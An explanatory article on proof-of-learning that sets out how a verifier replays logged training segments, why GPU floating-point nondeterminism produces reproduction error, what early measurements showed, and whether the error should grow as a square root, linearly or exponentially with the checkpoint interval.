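# How reproduction error grows with checkpoint interval in proof-of-learning

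## What is proof-of-learning, and what does a verifier replay?

Proof-of-learning lets one party, the prover, show another, the verifier, that it trained a machine-learning model in the way it claims. The prover saves copies of the model at regular points during training and records the data it used between them. The verifier uses this log to rerun parts of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for neural networks. It requires no change to training beyond the extra logging.

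Running the same training steps twice on graphics processors (GPUs) usually gives slightly different numbers, so the verifier cannot require an exact match. How much difference it has to allow depends on how many steps it reran.

Jia and colleagues intended proof-of-learning for two uses. The first is settling who owns a model. If a model leaks or its owner publishes it, several parties may claim to have trained it, but only the party that did the training produced all the intermediate versions. In this case, the prover is the owner and the verifier is a court or another legal body. The second use is checking outsourced training. A model owner who spreads the work over other people's machines needs to know that each worker did its share correctly, since a worker may return wrong results on purpose or because of a hardware fault. Here the worker is the prover and the owner is the verifier.

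The outsourcing case has become more important. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that hand the further training of an existing open model to a cloud provider, which could skip work to save money or plant hidden behaviour in the model. According to the paper, cryptographic proofs of training still take too much computation for routine use on large models, which is one reason replay remains attractive. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof-of-learning among the tools that could help verify claims about AI systems, but counts both its scaling to large models and its resistance to cheating as unsolved. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that later work has produced false logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training takes. A false log is one that did not come from the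 training it supposedly records.

### Steps, batches, epochs and checkpoints

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Training proceeds in steps. In each step the program takes a batch, a small set of training examples, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers on those examples are. It then works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to change the loss fastest, and shifts the weights a little the other way:

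W_t = W_(t−1) − η ∇L_(t−1)

Here W_t is all the weights after step t, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that step's batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales the change in the weights.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A run of E epochs with S steps each has T = E × S steps. Jia and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, which gives 390 steps per epoch. They ran 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps.

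A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, together with whatever else the program needs to resume from there. Many optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) keep information from earlier steps, such as a decaying sum of past gradients. A verifier who restored the weights without this information would compute the first update incorrectly. Jia and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning* repository therefore saves the optimiser's state and the position in the learning-rate schedule along with the weights.

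The checkpoint interval, k, is the number of steps between consecutive logged checkpoints, and those k steps form a segment. At k = 100, the run of 78,000 steps divides into 780 segments. At k = 390, each segment is one epoch. Many practitioners save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, in case a run crashes or an earlier version of the model turns out to be the best.

### What the log holds

The log has four parts:

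- the weights, every k steps from the start of training to the end;
- the batch indices, which identify the training examples that went into each step and their order;
- signatures of the training data, in the form of cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if the data change);
- the hyperparameters and other settings, such as the learning rate, the optimiser, the loss function and the design of the network.

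The signatures mainly help provers with private data. Such a prover can publish the hashes at once and hand over the examples only when a verifier asks for them. Because the hashes are already public, the prover cannot later invent a dataset to fit the log. Jia and colleagues describe hashing each step's data separately, but their released code computes one hash over the whole dataset.

To stop a thief from copying the log, the prover encrypts it with the verifier's public key, signs it and has it timestamped or entered in a public ledger. The verifier must also check the starting weights. Otherwise, a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. Weights the prover claims to have drawn at random must pass a statistical test against the stated distribution, and weights taken from an earlier model must come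 with that model's log.

### The check, step by step

To check the segment that begins at step t, the verifier does the following:

1. It obtains the batches that the log lists for steps t to t+k and compares their hashes with the logged ones.
2. It loads the logged checkpoint W_t, including the optimiser's state.
3. It trains for k steps on those batches, in the logged order and with the logged settings, and arrives at its own weights, W′_(t+k).
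4. It measures the distance between W′_(t+k) and the logged checkpoint W_(t+k).
5. It accepts the segment if this distance is at most δ, the tolerance.

One segment over the tolerance is enough for the verifier to reject the whole log.

Replaying a segment takes about as much computation as training it did, so replaying every segment takes roughly as much as a second training run. Jia and colleagues reduce this computation with a rule they call top-Q. An update is the change in weights over one segment, and the verifier can compute it without any training by subtracting neighbouring logged checkpoints. The verifier sorts the updates within each epoch by size and replays only the Q largest, for a total of Q × E segments over E epochs. If k is 39, for instance, an epoch has ten segments, and with Q = 2 the verifier replays two of them.

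The argument for this choice is that honest training tends to move the weights by small amounts, so a fabricated jump between unrelated checkpoints should appear near the top of the list. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) write in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a plain-language account of the work, that checking one or two segments per epoch sufficed against the kinds of cheating they had considered. But in the original paper, Jia and colleagues concede that a prover who knows Q could plan around it, and they suggest also checking some segments picked at random. Nguyen and colleagues pick all segments at random, and only after the prover has committed to its checkpoints.

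### Reproduction error and the distances behind it

The distance in step 4 above is the reproduction error:

ε(t) = d(W_(t+k), W′_(t+k))

A raw distance between two sets of weights is hard to interpret by itself, so Jia and colleagues compare it with a reference distance, d_ref. This is the average distance between two models of the same architecture trained independently on the same data, with different random starting weights and batch orders. The normalised reproduction error is the largest reproduction error over all segments, divided by d_ref. It is zero if the verifier reproduces every checkpoint exactly. If it is near one, the replay of at least one segment has ended about as far from the logged checkpoint as an independently trained model would be, so the comparison is no longer useful.

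The tolerance has to fit between these two quantities, above the largest error of an honest log and below the reference distance:

max ε < δ < d_ref

The upper limit is a very loose one, and in practice Jia and colleagues set δ about two orders of magnitude below d_ref.

The function d can be any of four distances. Three of them use the differences between corresponding weights. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of their absolute values, ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value. If a model had two weights that differed by 0.3 and −0.4, the ℓ1 distance would be 0.7, the ℓ2 distance 0.5 and the ℓ∞ distance 0.4. The fourth, cosine distance, is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, each treated as a vector with one component per weight.

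Jia and colleagues measured d_ref for two image classifiers, a smaller one (ResNet-20, on the CIFAR-10 pictures) and a larger one (ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100):

| Distance | What it measures | d_ref, ResNet-20 | d_ref, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of all absolute differences | 27,205 | 189,093 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the summed squares | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single difference | 2.68 | 0.90 |
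| Cosine | One minus the cosine of the angle | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The raw figures differ by orders of magnitude between distance measures, and the larger model has the larger ℓ1 figure but the smaller ℓ2 one. A reader can compare errors across models only after dividing them by d_ref. In the cosine row, a distance of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so "unrelated" here means close to perpendicular.

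Published figures are not always directly comparable. The cosine function in the *Proof-of-Learning* repository divides by the squared length of one vector instead of the product of both lengths, so its result also changes when the two vectors differ in length. Nguyen and colleagues divide the error by the distance the weights travelled during the segment, which is usually far less than d_ref, so an error of 0.1 on their scale usually represents a much smaller error than 0.1 on the scale of Jia and colleagues.

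Su and colleagues argue that a single distance can hide a deviation that affects only a few weights, and that comparing weights can understate a deviation in the gradients that produced them. Their system instead compares gradients, percentile by percentile.

### Why the same inputs give different weights

The verifier has the same starting weights, batches and settings as the prover, so any differences in their results come mostly from arithmetic. Computers store weights and gradients in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of nearly every operation to fit. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change their sum.

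A forum summary of the essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* has an example with three numbers, 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line, the computer first adds 0.1 to 10²⁰. Neighbouring double-precision numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so the sum rounds back to 10²⁰ and the 0.1 is lost. In the lower line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1. The numbers summed in real training rarely differ this much in size, and changing their order typically alters only the last digits of the result.

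Such sums occur throughout a neural network, including in matrix multiplication, normalisation and the calculation of losses and gradients (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). An ordinary processor may add a long list of numbers in order, while a GPU splits the list across thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial sums. The split depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication and, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), select one based on the type of GPU and the shape of the matrices. A prover and a verifier with different GPUs can therefore run identical code but add the numbers in different orders.

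Hardware differs in other ways too. Many chips can compute a × b + c in one operation, rounding once, or in two operations, rounding twice. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while others keep them. Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units on Nvidia's GPUs, add numbers in their own internal order and round at their own points, which *Hawkeye* (2026) describes as hard to imitate in software. PyTorch, a widely used training library, comes with no guarantee of exact repeatability across versions or platforms, even with identical random seeds (*Reproducibility*, 2026).

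Using the same GPU model only partly solves the problem. With one fixed kernel, the same input and the same seed, a GPU gives the same result every time, according to *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025). But *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that some training libraries choose their algorithm automatically while the program runs, and may choose a different one next time. It also notes that some kernels use atomic operations, in which parallel threads add to a shared total as each one finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. Thinking Machines, the company behind the essay with the three-number example, found that atomic operations don't cause the variation in deployed language models' answers. During training, however, Nguyen and colleagues report that the convolutions in their image classifier, the operations that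 scan a picture for patterns, did not repeat exactly on a GPU.

Randomness that isn't logged can add to the reproduction error. Image classifiers often train on pictures that the program flips or crops at random. The *Proof-of-Learning* repository logs which pictures went into each batch, but doesn't fix or save the random state that determines the flips and crops. A verifier who uses this code unchanged will train on the same pictures with different flips and crops, so some of the reproduction error will not come from rounding. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by saving that random state in every checkpoint.

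Jia and colleagues gather the noise from hardware and low-level software into a single term, z_t, which they add to the weights at each step:

W_(t+1) = W_t − η ∇L_t + z_t

They assume for convenience that these terms are independent of each other and follow the same distribution at every step. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* points out that researchers often treat floating-point noise as independent but have rarely tested this assumption on real hardware.

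### Why each replay starts from a logged checkpoint

A single z_t is tiny, but it shifts the weights slightly, so the next step computes a slightly different gradient and adds its own noise. Over a full run, these differences can grow large. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model. When Jia and colleagues replayed an entire run from its first checkpoint, the resulting model was almost as far from the logged one as an unrelated model would be.

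The verifier starts each segment from the logged weights, so error does not carry over from one segment to the next. After replaying the segment from W_0 to W_k, it records the distance between its own result, W′_k, and the logged W_k. It then discards W′_k and loads W_k to replay the next segment. Each distance therefore reflects only the noise that entered during that segment's k steps and how much those steps amplified it.

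Because the verifier starts each segment afresh, it can replay the segments in any order, skip most of them as the largest-updates check does, or divide them among several machines. Donaghy and colleagues published a language model with a checkpoint every 100 steps so that many volunteers can each check a few steps of a run that none of them could repeat alone.

The verifier confirms the path from W_0 to the final model one segment at a time, so each segment must start where the previous one ended. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, this happens automatically because the checkpoint that ends one segment is the same file that begins the next. Nguyen and colleagues record the start and end of each segment separately, and note that a full version of their system would also have to check that each end matches the following start.

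The checkpoint interval k therefore sets how many training steps the error can build up over before the verifier resets it. That is one step at k = 1 and, for the image classifiers above, a whole epoch at k = 390. An honest prover may need a wider tolerance to pass at the longer interval.

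## How large was the error in the first measurements?

The 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues that introduced proof-of-learning contains the first measurements of how reproduction error depends on the checkpoint interval. The largest error in ℓ2 distance was 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the reference distance when they replayed training one step at a time, and 82 to 96 percent when they replayed the whole run in one go. For the intervals in between, which a prover would normally use, the paper has a plotted curve and a few remarks in the text.

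### The training runs

The experiments used two residual networks (ResNets), a common design for image classifiers in which shortcuts carry the input of a group of layers past that group. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. ResNet-20 learned to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into 10 classes, and ResNet-50 learned the harder task of sorting CIFAR-100 pictures into 100 classes. All the pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and each dataset has 10,000 for testing in addition to those for training. Both models trained for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps.

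In the code that Jia and colleagues released, ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights and ResNet-50 has about 23.7 million. The code trains both using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. At each step, the optimiser multiplies a running sum of past gradients by 0.9, adds the new gradient and moves the weights in the opposite direction to the result. The learning rate falls in stages. For ResNet-20, it drops to a tenth of its starting value after epoch 100 and a hundredth after epoch 150.

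Jia and colleagues used the logged run's starting weights, batch order and training settings in every replay. The paper gives exact normalised errors for two checkpoint intervals, k = 1 and k = 78,000. At k = 1, the run is divided into 78,000 one-step segments. At k = 78,000, it is a single segment, so the replay uses no logged weights after the starting ones.

### One step compared with the whole run

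The table shows the normalised reproduction errors that Jia and colleagues report, with their spread:

| Distance | ResNet-20, k = 1 | ResNet-20, k = 78,000 | ResNet-50, k = 1 | ResNet-50, k = 78,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.974 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.001 | 0.903 ± 0.002 |
| ℓ2 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.955 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.002 | 0.815 ± 0.002 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.769 ± 0.052 | 0.004 ± 0.004 | 0.532 ± 0.070 |
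| Cosine | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.383 ± 0.002 |

Multiplying by d_ref turns these figures back into distances between weights. In ℓ2, where d_ref is 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50, the results are:

- ResNet-20: about 0.07 after one step and 68.2 after the whole run
- ResNet-50: about 0.12 after one step and 47.4 after the whole run

The whole-run replay of ResNet-20 was nearly as far from the logged model as an independently trained model would be. The cosine distance between the replayed and logged models was 0.76 (0.914 × 0.83), an angle of about 76 degrees, compared with about 80 degrees for independently trained models.

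The ResNet-50 replay resembled its logged model more closely. The two were about 47 degrees apart, compared with about 81 degrees for two unrelated ResNet-50 models. The normalised error depends on the distance measure and is 0.90 in ℓ1 but only 0.38 in cosine distance.

The resemblance may arise because the replay had the same starting weights and batch order as the logged run, while the models used to compute d_ref shared neither. Two runs that start from the same weights may always stay somewhat closer together than d_ref. If so, the maximum error for a replay is below one, and 0.815 may already be that maximum. Comparing two runs with the same starting weights but different batches would show what the maximum is, but Jia and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

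*Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* concludes that a verifier cannot reproduce an entire run and that the checkpoint interval k must be small enough to keep the error well below d_ref. It also presents the difference in error between the two intervals as support for its theorem that the entropy of training grows linearly with the number of steps.

At k = 1, honest logs had errors well below those of the false logs that Jia and colleagues built to test their scheme. In ℓ2, the honest logs had errors of 0.001 for ResNet-20 and 0.002 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.048 and 0.016 for the false logs.

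### Deterministic operations

PyTorch has a setting that restricts it to deterministic algorithms, which return the same result each time they run on the same machine and software. Jia and colleagues tested whether this setting made a whole-run replay more accurate.

Deterministic algorithms reduced the error considerably for ResNet-20. The ℓ2 error fell from 0.955 to 0.569 (from about 68 to 41 in absolute terms), which still left the replayed model more than half the reference distance away. The ℓ1 error fell from 0.974 to 0.582, the cosine error from 0.914 to 0.460 and the ℓ∞ error from 0.769 to 0.307. For ResNet-50, deterministic algorithms made no difference. The ℓ2 error was 0.816 with them and 0.815 without them, and the other three distances also stayed within their spread.

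Jia and colleagues report that the deterministic setting also greatly increased the computation needed for training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They do not explain the loss of accuracy, which is surprising because a deterministic algorithm should compute the same thing as an ordinary one apart from rounding.

Jia and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 did not benefit from deterministic algorithms because PyTorch's versions do not cover its main source of randomness. But the length of the replay could also explain the result. If, for example, the replay drifts as far as it can within 5,000 steps with ordinary algorithms, and deterministic algorithms reduce the noise enough to delay this until step 10,000, both replays would show the same error after 78,000 steps. The deterministic replay would still be much better over the first few thousand steps, so a verifier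 who replays 100 steps at a time could benefit. Jia and colleagues report the deterministic setting only for the whole run, so their figures cannot separate the two explanations. Newer methods aim for replays that match exactly.

### Checkpoints about one epoch apart

A prover who already saves a checkpoint every epoch needs no extra checkpoints for an interval of k = 390. Jia and colleagues write that the error at roughly this interval is "substantially below" the error from replaying the whole run, but they give no number for it in the text.

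For ResNet-20, the paper also reports that checkpoints one epoch apart (k = 390) gave a smaller error than deterministic operations did. The deterministic run had an ℓ2 error of 0.569, so the error at k = 390 must have been below that, or less than about 41 in absolute terms. This is only a loose upper limit. Errors of 0.5 and 0.01 would both satisfy it but would have very different consequences for the tolerance. For ResNet-50, we can conclude from the text only that the error was well below the whole-run figure of 0.815.

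Jia and colleagues interpret the comparison as favouring ordinary checkpoints, which do not slow training or reduce accuracy. However, the comparison is between a replay of 390 steps and one of 78,000. A prover could also use deterministic algorithms and save a checkpoint every epoch, which might produce a smaller error than either measure alone.

The released code gives indirect evidence about the error at shorter intervals. By default, the verification script by Jia and colleagues replays ResNet-20 in segments of 100 steps and accepts an ℓ2 distance of up to 10, which is 0.14 of d_ref. Its default limits for the other distances are stricter, at about 0.04 of d_ref for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and 0.01 for cosine distance. If they chose these limits so that logs of honest training would pass, the errors at k = 100 were below them. But they do not explain the choice, and the limits may be placeholders.

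### The learning-rate test

The learning rate scales every weight change, so it could also affect how quickly two runs separate. Jia and colleagues varied it while keeping the interval at 12 steps, about 3 percent of an epoch. Only a learning rate of 1 increased the error significantly, while rates of about 0.1 or lower made little difference.

A learning rate of 1 is a hundred times the released code's default of 0.01. Jia and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable at this rate, so a tiny difference between two runs can lead to different weights within a few steps.

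The lack of an effect at lower rates is harder to explain. If the noise came mainly from the gradients, the learning rate would scale it, and a rate ten times lower should add about a tenth as much noise per step. The result fits better with noise that enters the weights directly. Jia and colleagues model the noise this way, with a term z_t that is separate from the gradient term and does not depend on the learning rate. Rounding the weights when saving a checkpoint would add noise of this kind.

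The test is weak evidence about longer intervals. With a moderately high learning rate, small differences might grow too slowly to show up in 12 steps but become large over 390.

### Where the measured error came from

These experiments probably had other sources of error besides hardware rounding. The machines, the random changes to the images and the format of the saved weights may all have contributed.

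*Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compares the original error curve with one from Zhang and colleagues, who had produced false logs that passed the check. For honest logs, Zhang and colleagues reported errors about ten times smaller than the original ones. Fang and colleagues, who include several of the original authors, explain that the original experiments created the log on one machine and replayed it on another. They could get errors as small as Zhang and colleagues' only by replaying the log on the same machine. Between two machines, the error stayed larger even when they used deterministic operations and fixed every source of randomness as well as they could.

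They inferred that Zhang and colleagues used one machine for both tasks, but could not confirm this because they had not seen the code. If they are right, changing machines can account for about nine-tenths of the error, and a curve measured on one machine would greatly understate the error in most uses of proof-of-learning. A court settling an ownership dispute, for example, will rarely have the owner's computer. Jia and colleagues list successful verification on different hardware as one of their design goals.

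The released code does not log its random flips and crops, which are another possible source of error. Jia and colleagues do not state whether this affected their published measurements, but the size of the one-step error suggests that it may have. For ResNet-20, the ℓ1 error at k = 1 was about 27 (0.001 × 27,205), an average difference of 0.0001 for each of the 270,000 weights.

To judge whether that is large, one needs the typical size of a weight, which follows from the reference distances. Two vectors of equal length L with a cosine distance c are L√(2c) apart. For ResNet-20, the ℓ2 reference distance is 71.4 and the cosine one is 0.83, so:

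L = 71.4 / √(2 × 0.83) ≈ 55

Dividing by the square root of the number of weights gives a typical weight of about 0.1. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.1 are about 0.000000007 apart. After one step, the average weight differed by more than 10,000 times this gap.

Rounding errors in the gradient can exceed that smallest difference, but they should be a tiny fraction of the weight change in that step. Even if rounding altered the change by one percent, the step would have to move the average weight by 0.01, a tenth of its size, to cause a difference of 0.0001. Steps that large would quickly wreck the model. Different flips and crops could alter the change by far more than one percent, so they are a more likely explanation.

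Jia and colleagues also suggest that random-number generators whose output depends only on a seed could remove most or all of the noise. Such generators would make the flips and crops repeatable, but they would not affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers. However, the account by Fang and colleagues suggests that Jia's team did try to control the randomness in at least some experiments, and that differences between machines remained important.

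The format of the saved weights may also have added to the one-step error. Jia and colleagues describe storing weights in half precision, a 16-bit format that takes half the space, and report that the added error was minimal. Half-precision numbers near 0.1 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.00003. This is negligible next to the drift over a whole run, but nearly a third of the average one-step difference calculated above. The rounding error also stays the same however many steps the verifier replays, so it could make the total error look flatter at short intervals.

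### Why two points do not make a growth curve

The ℓ2 error of ResNet-20 rises about 955-fold between k = 1 and k = 78,000, while the number of steps rises 78,000-fold. We can infer little from this ratio about how the error grows between those points, because both figures have problems.

The one-step figure is too imprecise to give a reliable ratio. At three decimal places, a printed value of 0.001 could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 640 to 1,900. The reported spread is also as large as the value itself. In cosine distance, the one-step error is printed as zero, so the ratio can't be calculated.

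The whole-run figure has a different problem. The error stops growing once two models are about as far apart as they can get, so the final figure would be the same whether the replay reached an error of 0.95 near the end of training or many epochs earlier.

Each figure is also the largest error across all the segments in its run, and the number of segments falls from 78,000 at k = 1 to 200 at k = 390 and one at k = 78,000. The largest value in a big sample tends to be further above the average than the largest in a small one. If the errors followed a bell curve, for example, the largest of 78,000 would be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average and the largest of 200 about 2.7. The published one-step error therefore overstates a typical one-step error, and the typical error rises more steeply with k than the published maxima do.

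The maximum is still the right statistic for setting a tolerance, because a single segment over the limit is enough to reject an honest log. The average or median would be more useful for working out how the error grows with the checkpoint interval. The verification script by Jia and colleagues computes the distance for every segment and prints the average, so anyone who repeats the experiment can obtain it.

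The measured distance also leaves out the running averages that ResNets keep for batch normalisation, because the released code compares only the weights that training adjusts directly. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network, and after training it uses running averages of those values to do so. Two checkpoints could therefore have a small reproduction error but different running averages, which affect the model's answers.

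Finally, the measurements cover only two small image classifiers. In the released code, ResNet-50 has almost 90 times as many weights as ResNet-20 and trains on a different dataset, with images that are also randomly rotated. Its weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, is five times as strong. ResNet-50's one-step error is twice as large in ℓ2, but the difference is within the reported spread, and any of these factors could have caused even a clear difference. The results are therefore a poor basis for predicting the error of a larger model, such as a language model with a billion weights, which would be more than 40 times the size of ResNet-50.

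## Should the error grow as a square root, a straight line or an exponential?

The error can grow in any of these three ways, and it can also level off. The pattern depends on whether the noise from successive steps cancels or adds up, and on whether training shrinks or enlarges small differences between two copies of a model. Jia and colleagues explain the growth with a theorem about entropy, but the theorem is compatible with all of these patterns.

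### What the entropy theorem proves

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Ten tosses have ten bits, because there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences.

Jia and colleagues apply this idea to the whole sequence of weights that a training run passes through. Once the batches and settings are fixed, the next weights depend only on the current weights and on the noise term z_t. If we know W_t, the only uncertainty left about W_(t+1) is therefore the entropy of z_t. Because Jia and colleagues treat the noise as independent and identically distributed from step to step, each step adds the same amount of entropy. For a run from known starting weights:

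entropy of (W_1, …, W_T) = T × entropy of z_0

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" contains a theorem that the entropy of training grows linearly with the number of steps. The number of likely sequences grows exponentially with entropy, so the paper also describes the result as exponential growth in the number of possible training paths. It attributes the large error of a whole-run replay to "the linear increase in entropy".

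That last step does not follow, because entropy depends on how many outcomes are possible and how likely each one is, and not on how far apart they are. Suppose a number x starts at zero and changes with each toss of a coin:

- If x becomes x ± 1, it is typically about 10 away from zero after 100 tosses.
- If x becomes x/2 ± 1, it never gets further than 2 from zero.
- If x becomes 2x ± 1, it is typically more than 10²⁹ away from zero after 100 tosses.

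The sequence of values has an entropy of exactly 100 bits in all three cases. Replacing ±1 with ±0.001 would make every distance a thousand times smaller and leave the entropy unchanged. A number that rises by 1 at each step has no entropy, yet it ends up 100 away from zero.

The theorem is also about the whole path, while a verifier compares only the end of each segment. In the first coin example, the path has 100 bits of entropy after 100 tosses, but the final value has only about 4.4 bits because many paths end at the same number.

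The assumption about the noise is doubtful too. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, call it an "(over)simplified assumption" and add that nobody has a precise model of how noise affects training. Rounding is one reason to expect the noise to change during a run. Larger floating-point numbers are spaced further apart, so rounding errors change in size as the weights and gradients do.

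### How the error carries over from step to step

To work out the distance, we need to compare the two runs directly. Let W_i be the prover's weights after i steps of a segment and W′_i the verifier's. Both use the same batches, but each has its own noise:

W_(i+1) = W_i − η ∇L_i(W_i) + z_i

W′_(i+1) = W′_i − η ∇L_i(W′_i) + z′_i

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the difference between the runs, e_i = W′_i − W_i:

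e_(i+1) = e_i − η [∇L_i(W′_i) − ∇L_i(W_i)] + (z′_i − z_i)

The square brackets contain the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. While e_i is small, this is roughly H_i e_i, where H_i is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Writing ξ_i for z′_i − z_i, the difference between the two runs' noise, we get:

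e_(i+1) = (I − ηH_i) e_i + ξ_i, with e_0 = 0

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The error starts at zero because the verifier loads the prover's own checkpoint. The length of e_k is the reproduction error after k steps, measured in ℓ2 distance.

In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the existing error by 1 − ηh. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example:

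| Curvature h | Factor | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 1 | Stays the same |
| 5 (valley) | 0.5 | Halves at each step |
| −0.1 (ridge) | 1.01 | Grows by 1% a step |
| 21 (very narrow valley) | −1.1 | Changes sign and grows by 10% a step |

In general, an error shrinks if the curvature is between 0 and 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It grows if the curvature is negative, as on a ridge, because the two runs slide down in slightly different directions. It also grows if the curvature is above 2/η, as in a very narrow valley, because each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the opposite side.

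The curvature changes with every batch, so the error after many steps depends on the product of the growth factors. If they alternate between 1.5 and 0.6, their average is above one, but the error shrinks by 10 percent every two steps (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). The Lyapunov exponent measures this long-run growth as the average natural logarithm of the growth factor per step. Small differences grow exponentially if it is positive.

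*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) derives the same factor, I − ηH_i, for two runs that differ by a single disturbance at the start. A replay starts with no disturbance but adds a new one at every step. Later steps carry each disturbance forward, and the final error is the sum of these carried-forward disturbances.

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) also tracks the distance between two training runs from the same starting point. It does so to find how much a model changes when one training example changes, but its limits on growth apply here too. If the gradient changes at most β times as fast as the weights, one step at learning rate η can multiply the distance by at most 1 + ηβ. If the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped) and η is at most 2/β, a step cannot increase the distance. A strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least a fixed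 amount in every direction, makes the distance shrink when η is small enough.

### The possible growth laws

The error grows as the square root of the number of steps replayed, k, if training neither shrinks nor enlarges it and the noise at each step has a typical size s and averages to zero. The noise from different steps then points in unrelated directions and partly cancels. The squared lengths add up to k × s² on average, so the error is about s√k, and replaying four times as many steps doubles it.

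Part of the error grows in a **straight line** if ξ contains a constant bias b, which adds up to k × b over k steps instead of cancelling. Such a bias could arise if the prover's and verifier's GPUs consistently rounded the same operation differently. Runs on two identical machines might share the same bias, which would disappear when one run is subtracted from the other. Changing machines could therefore change how the error grows as well as its size.

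If the noise in each step has a random part of size s and a constant part of size b, the error after k steps is about √(ks² + k²b²). When b is a tenth of s, the constant part adds only half a percent to the error after one step. The two parts contribute equally after 100 steps, and the constant part contributes more from then on.

**Exponential.** If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a greater than one, random noise adds up to:

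s × √((a^(2k) − 1) / (a² − 1))

For small k, this is close to the square-root law. The exponential growth becomes visible once a^k is well above one.

If a is less than one, the same formula levels off at s / √(1 − a²), where old errors fade as quickly as new ones arrive. Bias also levels off, at b / (1 − a).

All these laws assume a small error, since the Hessian describes only the neighbourhood of one point. Once the runs are far enough apart to be effectively separate, the distance between them stops growing somewhere near d_ref. The limit is lower for a short segment, because both runs start from the same checkpoint and cannot end up further apart than the sum of the distances they have each moved from it. Hardt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single step and show that if no update is longer than σ, the gap grows by at most 2σ. Exponential growth therefore gives way to linear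 or slower growth once it reaches 2σ per step.

Rounding errors may or may not cancel in practice. In *Reproducibility in Optimization*, Ahn, Jain and colleagues (2022) model errors from random sampling as independent with an average of zero, so they tend to cancel. For numerical errors on GPUs, they assume only a maximum size, which allows all the errors to point in the same direction.

For smooth convex losses, they calculate the squared distance between two runs of T steps that both come within a of the lowest possible loss. If the gradient errors have size g, the squared distance is proportional to g²/(Ta²) for random errors and g²/a² for numerical ones. These results match the square-root and straight-line laws. One of their theorems uses a learning rate η proportional to 1/(aT). At that rate, random errors add up to about ηg√T = g/(a√T), and errors that all point the same way add up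 to ηgT = g/a. Squaring these sums gives the two results.

Ahn and colleagues' figure for numerical errors is a worst case, so it does not show that real GPU errors are biased. But given that worst case, a prover cannot assume square-root growth without evidence that the errors cancel.

They also find that a loss with sharp corners can turn even vanishingly small gradient errors into a large distance between runs. The common activation function ReLU creates such corners because its slope jumps from zero to one. The recursion above assumes the gradient changes smoothly, so it can underestimate the error when two runs fall on different sides of a corner.

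### A worked comparison

Suppose the error after one step is 0.001 of d_ref, as Jia and colleagues reported for ResNet-20. The table shows the normalised error that each law predicts:

| Case | k = 1 | k = 12 | k = 100 | k = 390 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, no amplification (√k) | 0.001 | 0.0035 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Constant bias (k) | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Random noise, amplified 1% a step | 0.001 | 0.0037 | 0.018 | 0.34 |
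| Random noise, damped 1% a step | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0066 | 0.0071 |

At 12 steps, the three cases with random noise are almost indistinguishable. At 100 steps, the amplified error is still less than twice the square-root one, and the straight line is far above both. By 390 steps, the amplified error is almost as large as the straight-line one.

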